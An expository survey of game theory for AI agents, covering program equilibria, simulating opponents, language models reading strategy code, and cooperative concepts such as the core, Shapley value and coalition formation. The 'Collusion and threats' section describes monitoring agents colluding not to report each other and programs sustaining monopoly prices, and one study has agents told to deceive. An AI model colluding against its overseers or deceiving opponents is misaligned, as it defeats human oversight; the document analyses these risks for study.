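This simulation-based program responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike, so differences in spaces and comments don't matter. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proved that it also cooperates with FairBot, which uses proofs, and that the two programs form an equilibrium. A company that chose proofs could therefore cooperate with one that chose simulation.

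The method can fail with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. That is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end. Running only one of the others, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the first player must punish whichever of the other two defects. If the first player runs only the second player's program and sees it defect, the first player can't tell whether that program was cheating or punishing the third player.

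Cooper and colleagues give all the programs the same list of random numbers, which sets how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives a shortened list, so it runs fewer levels than the program simulating it, and the process always stops. Because every program can look at all the others over several levels, it can work out who defected first. With a shared list, the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its guaranteed minimum. They also proved that without a shared list, simulation can't sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's comparison of program texts can.

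### Paying to simulate

Simulating another agent takes computing time, so an agent may want to do it only sometimes. In 2023, Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other before choosing its own move.

Suppose Ana's agent can trade with Ben's or refuse. If it refuses, each owner gets 1. If it trades, Ben's agent either sends, which gives each owner 3, or keeps, which gives Ana 0 and Ben 5. Without simulation, Ben's agent would keep, so Ana's refuses. Now suppose Ana's agent can pay 0.1 to simulate Ben's and see what it would do. If Ana's agent always paid, Ben's would always send, and paying would then be a waste.

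In one equilibrium, Ana's agent checks half the time and otherwise trades without checking, while Ben's agent keeps 10% of the time. A check saves Ana 1 whenever Ben's agent would keep, so it saves her 0.1 on average, which equals its cost. When Ben's agent keeps, it gets 5 if Ana's agent didn't check and 1 if it did, for an average of 3, the same as it gets by sending. Ana averages 2.7 and Ben 3, so both do much better than without simulation. Refusing to trade is still an equilibrium too. Kovařík and his colleagues also found games in which the option to simulate makes both players worse off.

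### What happened in practice

Members of the web forum LessWrong tested the idea in 2013 with a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse opponents' code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. No general method can predict a program's behaviour from its text, and these entrants also faced code written to beat them. Simulating an opponent could lead to endless loops, so the organisers of a 2014 follow-up provided a protected way to run an opponent's program.

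Language models can read code without a complete method for analysing it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 79.7% when it reasoned step by step. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

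That is accurate enough to support cooperation in the book swap if the errors are random. Suppose each agent sends only to programs it judges cooperative, and is wrong 12% of the time. Two such agents average about 2.87 each, while a program that always keeps gets 1.48 against one of them. But a cheat can write code that is especially easy to misread, so the average error rate on honest code is a poor guide to how well a model would detect a cheat. The models are old, and newer ones presumably read code better.

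In a second experiment, agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and for a coin-collecting game in which players lose two points when their opponent takes their coins. The agents rewrote their programs over ten stages and could read the opponent's previous version. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

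The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents adapted by rewriting their programs between stages instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, they dropped the inspection code and moved towards simple versions of tit-for-tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which higher-earning types became more common. In the coin game, agents whose only goal was their own payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established. It is hard to say how much transparency contributed, because ten rounds of play already let agents reward and punish each other, and the study had no comparison group that couldn't read code.

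Glass isolated the effect of reading more cleanly. In his game, one player has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. The recipient has no move, so the only thing that can protect it is what its strategy says. The strategies are short documents in ordinary English, and Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each would do after reading the recipient's. Nine strategies played every pairing in both roles, with payoffs that grow more slowly as the amount received rises. These are the totals for five of them:

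| Strategy | Rule | Total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those that also share with exploiters | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each agreed with at least 96% of Opus 4.6's 81 decisions. Conditional sharing did best, but the set-up favoured it because the giver loses only about a fifth of what the recipient gains, and seven of the nine strategies were conditional. When two Mirrors meet, their rule also allows them either to both share or to both take. Löb's theorem proves that two FairBots cooperate, but no such proof decided the outcome here; the language model chose sharing for the Mirrors.

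Even conditional cooperators can end up punishing each other. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous also rewards Selfish. Chivalry takes from the coalition for taking from Generous, and the coalition takes from Chivalry in return, even though both would punish Selfish.

### Unreadable networks and false copies

Most current agents run on neural networks, and nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its billions of parameters. To get around this, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has language models write the agents' strategies as ordinary code, which other models can interpret and answer with code of their own. The paper tests this on simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where agents have little reason to write misleading code. Simulating an agent doesn't require understanding its network,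 but it does require access to a working copy. Ana's agent would also need to know Ben's instructions and anything else his agent had read, because these affect how his agent behaves as much as the network does.

A more serious problem is that Ben can show Ana one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move the player chooses, equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the book swap, Ana and Ben therefore go back to keeping their books. Testing an agent beforehand doesn't solve this if the agent can distinguish the test from the real interaction.

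Tennenholtz's shared computer removes the problem as long as everybody trusts it to run the programs it displays and act on their output. A marketplace could provide such a computer. The marketplace's job would be simpler than the umpire's in cooperative game theory, because it wouldn't have to judge anybody's behaviour or collect damages. But a computer can't post a paper book, so the marketplace would still have to make Ben's agent send the book after his program outputs "send".

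Agents may not need full information about each other's programs, however. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, software that checks proofs, to verify what each of eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma would do against every other. They then gave each program only a partial signal about which of the eight it faced. A program cooperated if the signal made it at least, say, 80% likely that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removed.

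At the 80% setting, with signals based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium gave mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it as better-earning programs became more common. The threshold fell to 0.14 when programs required only 50% confidence, and cooperation needed full transparency when they required certainty. These sharp thresholds depend partly on an assumption about an unsolved problem in proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Because the model includes only eight programs, its results don't show how much two language models would need to know about each other to cooperate.

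### Collusion and threats

Duclaux and colleagues see cooperation between AI agents as the danger. Developers sometimes use one agent to check another's work, and the two could agree not to report each other. If each agent would gain by reporting the other, but both would rather neither reported than both did, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which people want them to defect.

Readable programs would also help the two lamp sellers. Suppose each submits a program that charges $20 if it can prove that the rival will do the same, and otherwise charges $10. By the FairBot argument, both charge $20. If one seller submits a program to undercut the other, the other's program charges $10 and the first seller sells nothing. The sellers can keep the monopoly price even if they compete for a single week, because they don't need the threat of future retaliation.

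Designers can respond by controlling who sees what. For example, a regulator could be able to read the sellers' programs while the sellers' agents could not read each other's. Duclaux and colleagues recommend treating the information available to agents as a design choice. Their theorem supports this, because agents that can't detect a change in each other's behaviour can't respond to it. But agents running on the same model may know a good deal about each other, whatever the designer hides.

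Transparency also makes threats more believable. In the bicycle sale, Ben could submit a program that refuses to pay more than $61. Ana's agent can read the code and see that Ben's program will never accept a higher price, and selling at $61 is better for her than no sale. Without access to the code, her agent might reasonably suspect a bluff. Ana can likewise submit a program that refuses to sell for less than $80 to any buyer whose program makes such demands. If Ben knows this before he submits his program, he does better to offer $80. If they submit at the same time, both can stick to their demands, and the sale fails even though Ben would have paid up to $100.

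## What a coalition is worth and how its members share it

When three agents bargain instead of two, an agent that demands too much can be left out of a deal between the other two. Suppose the agents of three shops are ordering packaging from a supplier that discounts only joint orders. Agents 1 and 2 would save $90 by ordering together, agents 1 and 3 would save $80, and agents 2 and 3 would save $70. All three together would save $120, and they have to agree on how to divide it.

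Cooperative game theory describes this situation with a *characteristic function* v, a rule that gives the total value each possible coalition can secure by itself. Here,

v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0, v(12) = 90, v(13) = 80, v(23) = 70, v(123) = 120.

### Divisions that no group would leave

The *core* consists of the divisions of the total value that no coalition can improve on by breaking away. Agents 1 and 2 could save $90 without agent 3, so they must get at least $90 between them, which leaves at most $30 for agent 3. Similarly, agent 2 can get at most $40 because agents 1 and 3 could save $80, and agent 1 can get at most $50 because agents 2 and 3 could save $70. These limits add up to the $120 that all three save together, so the only division in the core gives $50 to agent 1, $40 to agent 2 and $30 to agent 3. If all three saved $130 together, the core would contain many divisions, including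 $55, $45 and $30.

A division in the core can still look unfair. Suppose a job worth $100 needs a dataset and a computer. One agent has the only dataset, and two others have a computer each. The only division in the core gives the whole $100 to the agent with the dataset. If one of the computer owners got anything, the other two agents could leave it out and split the $100 so that each got more.

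### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different division in the early 1950s. The *Shapley value* pays each player its average added value over all orders of joining. If agent 1 joins first, it adds nothing. If agent 2 joins next, it adds $90, and agent 3 then adds the remaining $30. The packaging example has six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
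| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| **Average** | **45** | **40** | **35** |

For n players, the payment to player i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every coalition S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

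Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions. The payments add up to the total value (efficiency). Two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment (symmetry). A player that never adds anything gets nothing (the null-player condition). When two games are combined, each player's payment is the sum of its payments in the separate games (additivity).

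These conditions fix the payments because any characteristic function can be split in exactly one way into simpler games, each of which produces value only when every member of one particular group is present. In the packaging example, the games for the three pairs produce 90, 80 and 70. These add up to 240 when all three agents are present, which is 120 more than the three produce together, so the game for the group of three has to produce −120. In each simple game, the first three conditions require the group's members to share the amount equally and everyone else to get nothing. By additivity, agent 1 gets 90/2 + 80/2 − 120/3 = 45.

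The conditions don't ensure that the agents would accept the result. The Shapley value gives agents 1 and 2 a total of $85, but they could save $90 by ordering without agent 3. They could then take $47.50 and $42.50, which is $2.50 more for each. In the dataset example, the Shapley value pays the dataset's owner $66.67 and each computer owner $16.67. Many people would find this fairer than the core's division, but the dataset's owner and either computer owner would do better by leaving together.

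The conflict would disappear if all three agents together saved at least $127.50, because the Shapley value would then be in the core. Shapley proved in 1971 that this value is always in the core of a *convex* game, where a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller one inside it. The packaging game isn't convex, because agent 1 adds $90 when it joins agent 2 but only $50 when it joins agents 2 and 3. *Improving Network Threat Detection* (2025) applies Shapley's theorem to three language-model agents that detect network attacks together, but only assumes that their game is convex. That is a strong assumption, because agents that notice the same attacks add less together than the sum of what each would add alone.

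### When every division gives somebody a reason to leave

Now suppose a handling fee cuts the saving from the three-way order to $110. By the same reasoning as before, agent 3 can get at most $20, agent 2 at most $30 and agent 1 at most $40. These limits add up to only $90, so no division of the $110 satisfies every pair, and the core is empty. The three agents together still save more than any pair, but however they divide the money, some pair would do better without the third agent.

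Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found the general condition for a core to exist in the 1960s. Give each coalition S a weight λ_S of at least 0, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. We can think of the weights as the share of their time that players spend in each coalition. The core contains at least one division if and only if, for every such set of weights,

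Σ_S λ_S · v(S) ≤ v(N),

where N is the coalition of all the players. In the packaging example, the weights that matter are 1/2 for each pair, so that each agent spends half its time with each of the others. The left side is then (90 + 80 + 70)/2 = 120. The condition just holds when the three-way order saves $120 and fails when it saves $110.

Some kinds of cooperation always have a non-empty core. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (2026) shows that its model of joint investment is one of them, a *linear production game*. In such a game, the members of a coalition pool their resources, and a linear program determines the coalition's value, with the same rules for turning resources into value in every coalition. Solving the program also gives a price for each resource, and paying the members for their resources at those prices produces a division in the core.

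If the core is empty, the agents can use the *least core*, which makes the largest shortfall, the amount a coalition could gain by leaving, as small as possible. With $110 to divide, it pays $46.67, $36.67 and $26.67, which leaves every pair $6.67 short of what it could save on its own. The Shapley value would leave the pair of agents 1 and 2 $11.67 short. If arranging a separate order costs a pair more than $6.67, the least-core division may hold in practice. The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third, and so on until only one division remains.

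### Stable sets and a game that has none

One division *dominates* another if some coalition could secure its members' shares of the first without outside help, and every member would get more than under the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 solution was the *stable set*, a set of divisions in which none dominates another and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

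Suppose any two of three agents can earn 100, and all three together also earn 100. The core is empty, but the divisions (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50) form a stable set. Moving from one of these to another benefits only one agent, and that agent can earn nothing alone. In any other division, at least two agents get less than 50, so they could pair up and take 50 each. In this stable set, two agents share equally and the third gets nothing, but the set doesn't determine which two. The same game has other stable sets. In one of them, agent 3 always gets 10 and the other two divide the remaining 90 in any way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of each stable set as a possible social convention, so they were not troubled that a game could have several.

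Whether every game has at least one stable set was an open question for more than twenty years. Lucas (1968) settled it in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* with a ten-player game that has none. The ten players can earn 5 in total. Players 1 and 2 can earn 1 as a pair, as can 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 10. The five odd-numbered players can earn 4 together, certain groups of three or four can earn 2 or 3, and all other groups earn nothing. The game does have a core, which includes the division that gives each odd-numbered player 0.8 and each even-numbered player 0.2. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* later showed that some games with 14 or more players have neither a stable set nor a core.

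These results depend on players looking only one step ahead. John Harsanyi objected in 1974 that a coalition might move to a division it knows won't last if it expects other coalitions' responses to leave it better off in the end. In *Lucas' Counter Example Revisited*, Diamantoudi and Xue (2005) applied two versions of this idea to Lucas's game and found a stable set under both. *An existence result for farsighted stable sets of games* (2011) proved that such a set exists for every game with finitely many players, as long as the payoffs they could accept are bounded. But foresight doesn't always narrow the prediction. In one of Diamantoudi and Xue's versions, Lucas's game has several stable sets, each of which can consist of a single division.

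### What has to be true of the agents

A characteristic function describes a group well only if its members can transfer value freely, their agreements are binding, and what a coalition can earn doesn't depend on what outsiders do. Agents that pay each other can come close to meeting the first condition when the value is money, because software can divide a $120 saving to the cent. They fall further short when the value is something else, such as an urgent medical appointment, because sending $20 to a patient's agent can't make up for the patient missing it.

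Payment software can also make part of an agreement binding. If a marketplace receives the packaging discount and pays out the agreed shares automatically, agent 3 doesn't have to trust agent 1 to pass on its money. But the marketplace can't guarantee that an agent does the work it promised. A pair that leaves also needs an enforceable agreement of its own. If agents 1 and 2 couldn't rely on each other outside the marketplace, their threat to leave with $90 would not be credible, and the Shapley division might still be stable.

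A coalition's value can depend on what outsiders do, even when its members are software agents. *Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (2026), which models how to share the revenue from vehicles' unused computing power, defines a coalition's value as the most it can achieve independently of the remaining players. This works if there are enough computing tasks for everyone. If two groups compete for the same tasks, what one group earns depends on whether the other has formed. Similarly, if the three shops sell the same goods, a discount for agents 1 and 2 could take customers from agent 3's shop, so agent 3's value alone would no longer be 0. A rule that assigns each coalition one fixed number can't represent these effects on outsiders.

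### Too many coalitions to check

Finding out what each coalition is worth also takes time. A group of n agents has 2ⁿ − 1 possible coalitions, or 7 for three agents and more than a billion for thirty. At one minute per coalition, testing all the coalitions of thirty agents would take about 2,000 years, and a single test can take much longer than a minute. *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (2026), which concerns organisations that train a model together, points out that the standard method would require training a separate model for every subset of the organisations.

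Computer scientists have treated the difficulty of this computation as an objection to the theory itself. According to *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008), Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou argued that realistic agents have limited resources for making decisions, so a good solution should also be one they could compute.

We can estimate the Shapley value by averaging over a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them. In the packaging example, agent 1's added value has a standard deviation of 35 across the six orders, so an estimate from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 35/√100 = 3.5. That is accurate enough to show that all three agents contribute a good deal, but it would rank agents 1 and 2 in the wrong order about one time in five. Sampling is unnecessary with only three agents, but the same error formula applies with thirty.

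Removing a language model agent from a team also changes what the other agents read and write. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only a single run of the full team. The method traces each scored part of the final answer back through the run's messages, identifies which sets of agents supplied enough material to support it, and computes Shapley values from those sets. In a medical question-answering task with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every coalition, about what we would expect from one run instead of seven. The two methods ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.814.

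But a record of one run can't show what would have happened without an agent. If agent 1 supplied a fact that agent 2 would otherwise have looked up, agent 1 gets credit for a contribution the team didn't need. Jiang and colleagues found cases in more complicated teams where an agent's traced contribution didn't match the damage done when that agent failed. The tracing also relies on a language model to judge which messages supported which, though different judges led to similar results.

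### Credit within teams of language models

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley value to help self-interested language-model agents agree on payments. In its simplest test, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever that lets the other leave through a door and earn 10. Neither can earn anything alone, so the Shapley value splits the net gain of 9 equally, giving each agent 4.5. The agent that escapes therefore owes the other 5.5. The agents consistently failed without negotiation, but with the full method they cooperated and divided the gain roughly according to the Shapley value.

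A harder test was a game in which four heroes fight a powerful enemy. A hero earns 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or for taunting, which draws the enemy's attacks to itself. At the easiest level, heroes that could only negotiate absorbed 300 points of damage by taunting, compared with 5,100 for heroes that used Shapley-Coop. The final shares were within 2.9 percentage points of those Hua and colleagues considered correct. When the agents skipped reviewing contributions afterwards, the largest error was 6.26 percentage points.

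The results were less impressive in a simulated software company, where six agents negotiated shares for two projects. Hua and colleagues compared the shares with a benchmark based on lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Only seven of the twelve shares fell within the benchmark's ranges, even though some of the ranges were wide. On one project, the chief technology officer got 25%, while the top of the benchmark's range was 11.7%. The benchmark counts what each member produced, not how the team would have done without that member, so it isn't a Shapley value either.

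The formula for reviewing contributions also has a problem. It averages over all coalitions but uses the same number every time, the amount an agent adds to the full team, so the average is just that amount, called a *leave-one-out* score. In the packaging example, the leave-one-out scores are 50, 40 and 30, which happen to add up to the total saving of $120. If the total saving were $110, the scores would be 40, 30 and 20, leaving $20 that nobody gets. In the lever game, each agent's score is 9, although there is only 9 to share. The programmer in the software company argued that "Without me, no app exists", and the chief technology officer claimed to have enabled the entire project. If both were right, leave-one-out would credit each with the whole app, while the Shapley value would split the credit between them.

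Developers can also use such scores to train agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trained a team of a planner and several workers, and rewarded each worker partly for how much worse the result became when its part was removed. The study describes this score, again a leave-one-out score, as an approximation to the Shapley value. Across four benchmarks, the team improved on earlier multi-agent methods by an average of 14.05%. The most informative comparison is with a method that gave every agent the same reward for the team's result. That method averaged 30.81 and the new one 32.56, so individual credit probably helped, but not by much. The new method also rewarded agents for using tools correctly, which may explain some of the difference.

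In that team, every role ran on the same model, so no agent could leave and no operator had to be paid. A credit score can be useful for training even if it would be a bad basis for payment. Agents with different operators could leave for a better offer. Whether they would stay depends on what they could earn elsewhere, alone or with some of their teammates, and a score of how much they helped on one task doesn't measure that.

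*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses the least core rather than the Shapley value to divide credit among the owners of web pages that an AI system uses to answer a question. A coalition of pages is worth 1 if the system can answer correctly from those pages alone, and 0 if it can't. The core is then empty unless at least one page belongs to every coalition worth 1. Suppose one page contains the whole answer, and two others contain it between them. The single page and the pair are each worth 1, but the total credit is also 1, so at least one of them must get half or less.

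Thirty-two pages can form more than four billion coalitions. Harris and colleagues proposed a division, searched for coalitions that it underpaid, corrected the division and repeated the process. On one set of questions, this typically took about 2,200 calls to a language model and worked about as well as simple random sampling with 8,192 calls. Using a language model to guess which coalitions were underpaid cut this to between 64 and 145 calls, usually with somewhat worse results. Even after the longer search, the shortfall was about 0.64, so some groups of pages that could answer the question alone got only about 36% of the credit. Whether the pages' owners would withdraw them depends on whether another AI company would pay more, which can't be worked out from the accuracy of the answers.

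## Which coalitions form and whether they last

Agents that could earn more elsewhere may leave a coalition, and sometimes every agent is better off if they do. For example, thirty agents on one team might spend most of their time passing messages, while ten teams of three would get the work done. Game theorists call a division of all the agents into separate coalitions a *coalition structure*. A company that runs all the agents can look for the structure with the highest total value and assign each agent to a team. Agents with different operators choose their own partners, and they may settle on a structure with a lower total value or never settle at all.

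### The best division into teams

There are 15 ways to divide four agents into coalitions, 115,975 ways to divide ten, and about 52 trillion ways to divide twenty. Finding the most valuable division is the problem of *coalition structure generation*. Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, in *Coalition Structure Generation* (2015), explain the standard shortcut, *dynamic programming*, which solves small problems first and reuses the answers. Let f(C) be the most that the members of coalition C can produce if they are free to split up further. Then

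f(C) = max{v(C), max [f(C′) + f(C″)]},

where the inner maximum covers every way of splitting C into two parts. The method works through the single agents, then the pairs, then the groups of three, and so on. In their example, four agents are worth 30, 40, 25 and 45 alone.

| Coalition | Value together | Best value from a split | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 1, 3 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
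| 1, 4 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| 2, 3 | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| 2, 4 | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| 3, 4 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 115 | 120 | 120 |
| All four | 140 | 150 | 150 |

The 150 in the last row of the table comes from splitting the four agents into the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Agents 1 and 2 are worth more apart (70 against 50) and agents 3 and 4 are worth more together (80 against 70), so the best division has agents 1 and 2 each working alone and agents 3 and 4 working as a pair.

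For n agents, the method makes (3ⁿ − 1)/2 comparisons. The 3 appears because each comparison puts every agent in one part of the split, in the other part, or outside the coalition. Ten agents need 29,524 comparisons, about a quarter of the number of possible divisions. Twenty agents need 1.7 billion, compared with 52 trillion possible divisions. But each extra agent triples the work, and Rahwan and colleagues put the time for thirty agents at hours on a desktop computer.

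Some of the comparisons are unnecessary. With four agents, we can reach every possible division by splitting the whole group and then splitting pairs, so we can skip the 12 of the 25 splits that divide a group of three. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) works out in advance which sizes of coalition are worth splitting. In the worst case, its program took 1.0 second for 20 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22, compared with 2.2 and 19.8 seconds for an older method that also skips splits. The upper bound on its running time still grows as 3ⁿ for n agents. If the time tripled with each added agent, 30 agents would take about 14 hours and 40 agents nearly a century.

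*Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) points out that dynamic programming produces nothing useful until it has processed a large share of the coalitions, so a designer who runs out of time gets little from it. The paper proposes methods that find a rough answer quickly and keep improving it. Another approach is to check only the whole group and every split of it into two. For ten agents this means checking 512 divisions, and the best of them is worth at least a tenth of the optimum, as long as no coalition has a negative value. This is because every coalition appears in at least one of those divisions, so the best division is worth at least as much as any single coalition, and the optimum contains at most ten coalitions. Also checking the division in which every agent works alone raises the guarantee to a fifth. These guarantees are weak, but Rahwan and colleagues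 report a proof that no search of fewer than 512 divisions can guarantee anything.

All these methods start from a list of what every coalition is worth, and making the list may take much longer than searching it. The shortcuts also fail if a coalition's value depends on how the outsiders organise themselves, as when two shops' joint discount takes customers from a third. We then can't infer anything about the value of one division of the agents into coalitions from the value of another, so without further assumptions we have to check them all.

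### Assembling one team for one task

A designer often needs only one good team. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, Eslami (2026) defines a team's net value as what it produces minus the cost of running each member. His method starts with an empty team and repeatedly adds the agent that would most increase the team's output, stopping when that increase is no larger than the agent's cost.

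Eslami tested this on 500 simulated tasks with eight imaginary agents, each described by scores for six skills. The method achieved 99.5% of the best possible net value with an average of 1.96 agents per task, while using all eight agents achieved only 38.8%. The simulation involved no language models. It also suited the method, because the agents' skills overlapped and each new member added less than the one before. When Eslami dropped that assumption or made the estimates of value noisy, the result fell to as little as 66%. The method can do even worse. If a planner and a coder are useless separately but worth 10 together, and each costs 1, adding either one alone brings no gain, so the method selects neither.

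When the agents belong to different owners, the designer also has to pay them enough to take part. In *Internet of Agentic AI*, Yang and Zhu (2026) describe how a computer with a task it can't do alone might recruit help across a network. It first searches its immediate neighbours for a team that has all the necessary skills and whose costs the reward would cover. If it finds none, it searches its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. If several teams at the same distance would work, it picks the one that needs the least effort. Because it stops at the first distance where any team would work, it can miss a more efficient team further away.

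Suppose the reward is $100 and the three members of a team have costs of $30, $30 and $20. That leaves $20 to share, so each member can make a profit. But Yang and Zhu assume that there is only one task, so an agent that declines it earns nothing. If another task offered one member a profit of $25, the team couldn't match it even by giving that member the whole $20. Yang and Zhu leave competing tasks for later work. Eslami also leaves open whether his teams would stay together.

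### When agents choose their own coalitions

In a *hedonic game*, each player cares only about who is in its own coalition. The members can't make a coalition more attractive by paying one another, so the model suits agents whose payoffs follow a fixed rule, such as an equal split. It doesn't cover agents that stay out of a coalition to benefit from what the others agree to do.

A division is *Nash-stable* if no agent would rather work alone or move to another coalition in the division. It is *individually stable* if no agent would rather work alone or move to another coalition where no member objects. It is *core-stable* if no group exists whose members would all rather leave and form their own coalition.

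In a two-agent example from *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), stability depends on whether agents can refuse a newcomer. A strong agent produces 0.85 alone and a weak one 0.25. Together they produce only 0.63, because the weak agent adds no new skill and working together has a cost. Split equally, this gives each about 0.32, so the weak agent gains by joining the strong one and the strong agent gains by leaving. Neither division is Nash-stable, and the weak agent can keep following the strong one forever. If the strong agent can refuse, they stay apart, and that division is both individually stable and core-stable.

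A division can also be Nash-stable without being core-stable. Suppose each of three agents gets 1 by working alone, 0 in a pair, and 2 if all three work together. When all of them work alone, no agent gains by joining another, but all three would gain by joining together.

Some games have no stable division under any of the three definitions. Suppose three research agents can share data with a partner. Agent 1 benefits most from agent 2's data, agent 2 from agent 3's, and agent 3 from agent 1's. Each agent gets a payoff of 3 with its best partner, 2 with the other one, and 1 alone. If all three work together, they interfere with one another and each gets 0.

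| Current division | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | Agent 2 leaves to join agent 3, and both gain |
| 2 and 3 together, 1 alone | Agent 3 leaves to join agent 1, and both gain |
| 1 and 3 together, 2 alone | Agent 1 leaves to join agent 2, and both gain |
| Everyone alone | Any two agents join up, and both gain |
| All three together | Any agent leaves to work alone, and it gains |

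These agents will keep changing partners unless switching costs the agent that leaves at least 1, which is what it gains by doing so.

Agents can't keep switching coalitions forever if every two agents value each other equally and each agent's payoff is the sum of its values for its partners. An agent that gains 1 by moving then also raises the total value of all pairs that share a coalition by 1. This total can't rise forever, so the agents must eventually stop at a Nash-stable division. The research agents don't meet this condition, because agent 1 values agent 2 at 3 and agent 2 values agent 1 at only 2. For many kinds of hedonic game, deciding whether a stable division exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

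### Agents that look ahead

When agent 2 leaves agent 1 for agent 3, it gains only until agent 3 leaves it for agent 1. Agent 2 is then alone with a payoff of 1, when it could have kept 2 by staying. If agent 2 foresees this, it may decide to stay.

Michael Chwe built a definition of stability on this idea in 1994. He considered chains of moves in which every group that moves prefers the end of the chain to its position when it moves. A division passes his test if every departure from it is risky, meaning that the departure could lead, directly or through such a chain, to another division that passes and leaves at least one member of the departing group no better off than before.

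All three pairings pass, because the agent tempted to leave could end up alone. The division in which everybody works alone also passes, because if agents 1 and 2 joined up, agent 2 might leave for agent 3, and agent 1 would be alone again. Only the division that puts all three together fails, because an agent that leaves it can't end up with less than 1. Chwe's test therefore finds stable outcomes where the hedonic definitions find none, but it excludes only one of the five divisions. He intended it to exclude only outcomes that we can confidently rule out. Predicting which of the other four will occur requires knowing what the agents expect one another to do.

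### Bargaining over who joins

Hedonic games also leave out negotiation. In 1993, Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta published a model in which agents bargain over membership and shares at the same time. One agent proposes a coalition and a way to divide its value, and the other proposed members accept or refuse in turn. If they all accept, the coalition's members leave with their shares and the remaining agents go on bargaining. If one refuses, it makes the next proposal, after a delay that slightly reduces the value of everyone's payoff.

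In the example of the three shops that order packaging together, agents 1 and 2 can save $90, agents 1 and 3 $80, agents 2 and 3 $70, and all three $120. Suppose the agents lose almost nothing by waiting and agent 1 makes the first proposal. If it offers agent 2 much less than half of the $90, agent 2 can refuse and make agent 1 the same offer, so they settle on about $45 each. Agent 3 would refuse anything below about $35, because it could make the next proposal, offer agent 1 $45 and keep the rest of their $80. Including everybody would therefore leave agent 1 with about $120 − $45 − $35 = $40, which is less than the $45 it gets by ordering with agent 2 alone. Agent 1 therefore leaves agent 3 out, and the three shops forgo $30 of possible savings.

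If agent 3 makes the first proposal, it orders with agent 1, and agent 2 gets nothing. A marketplace platform might decide who proposes first, and so could determine which shop is left out.

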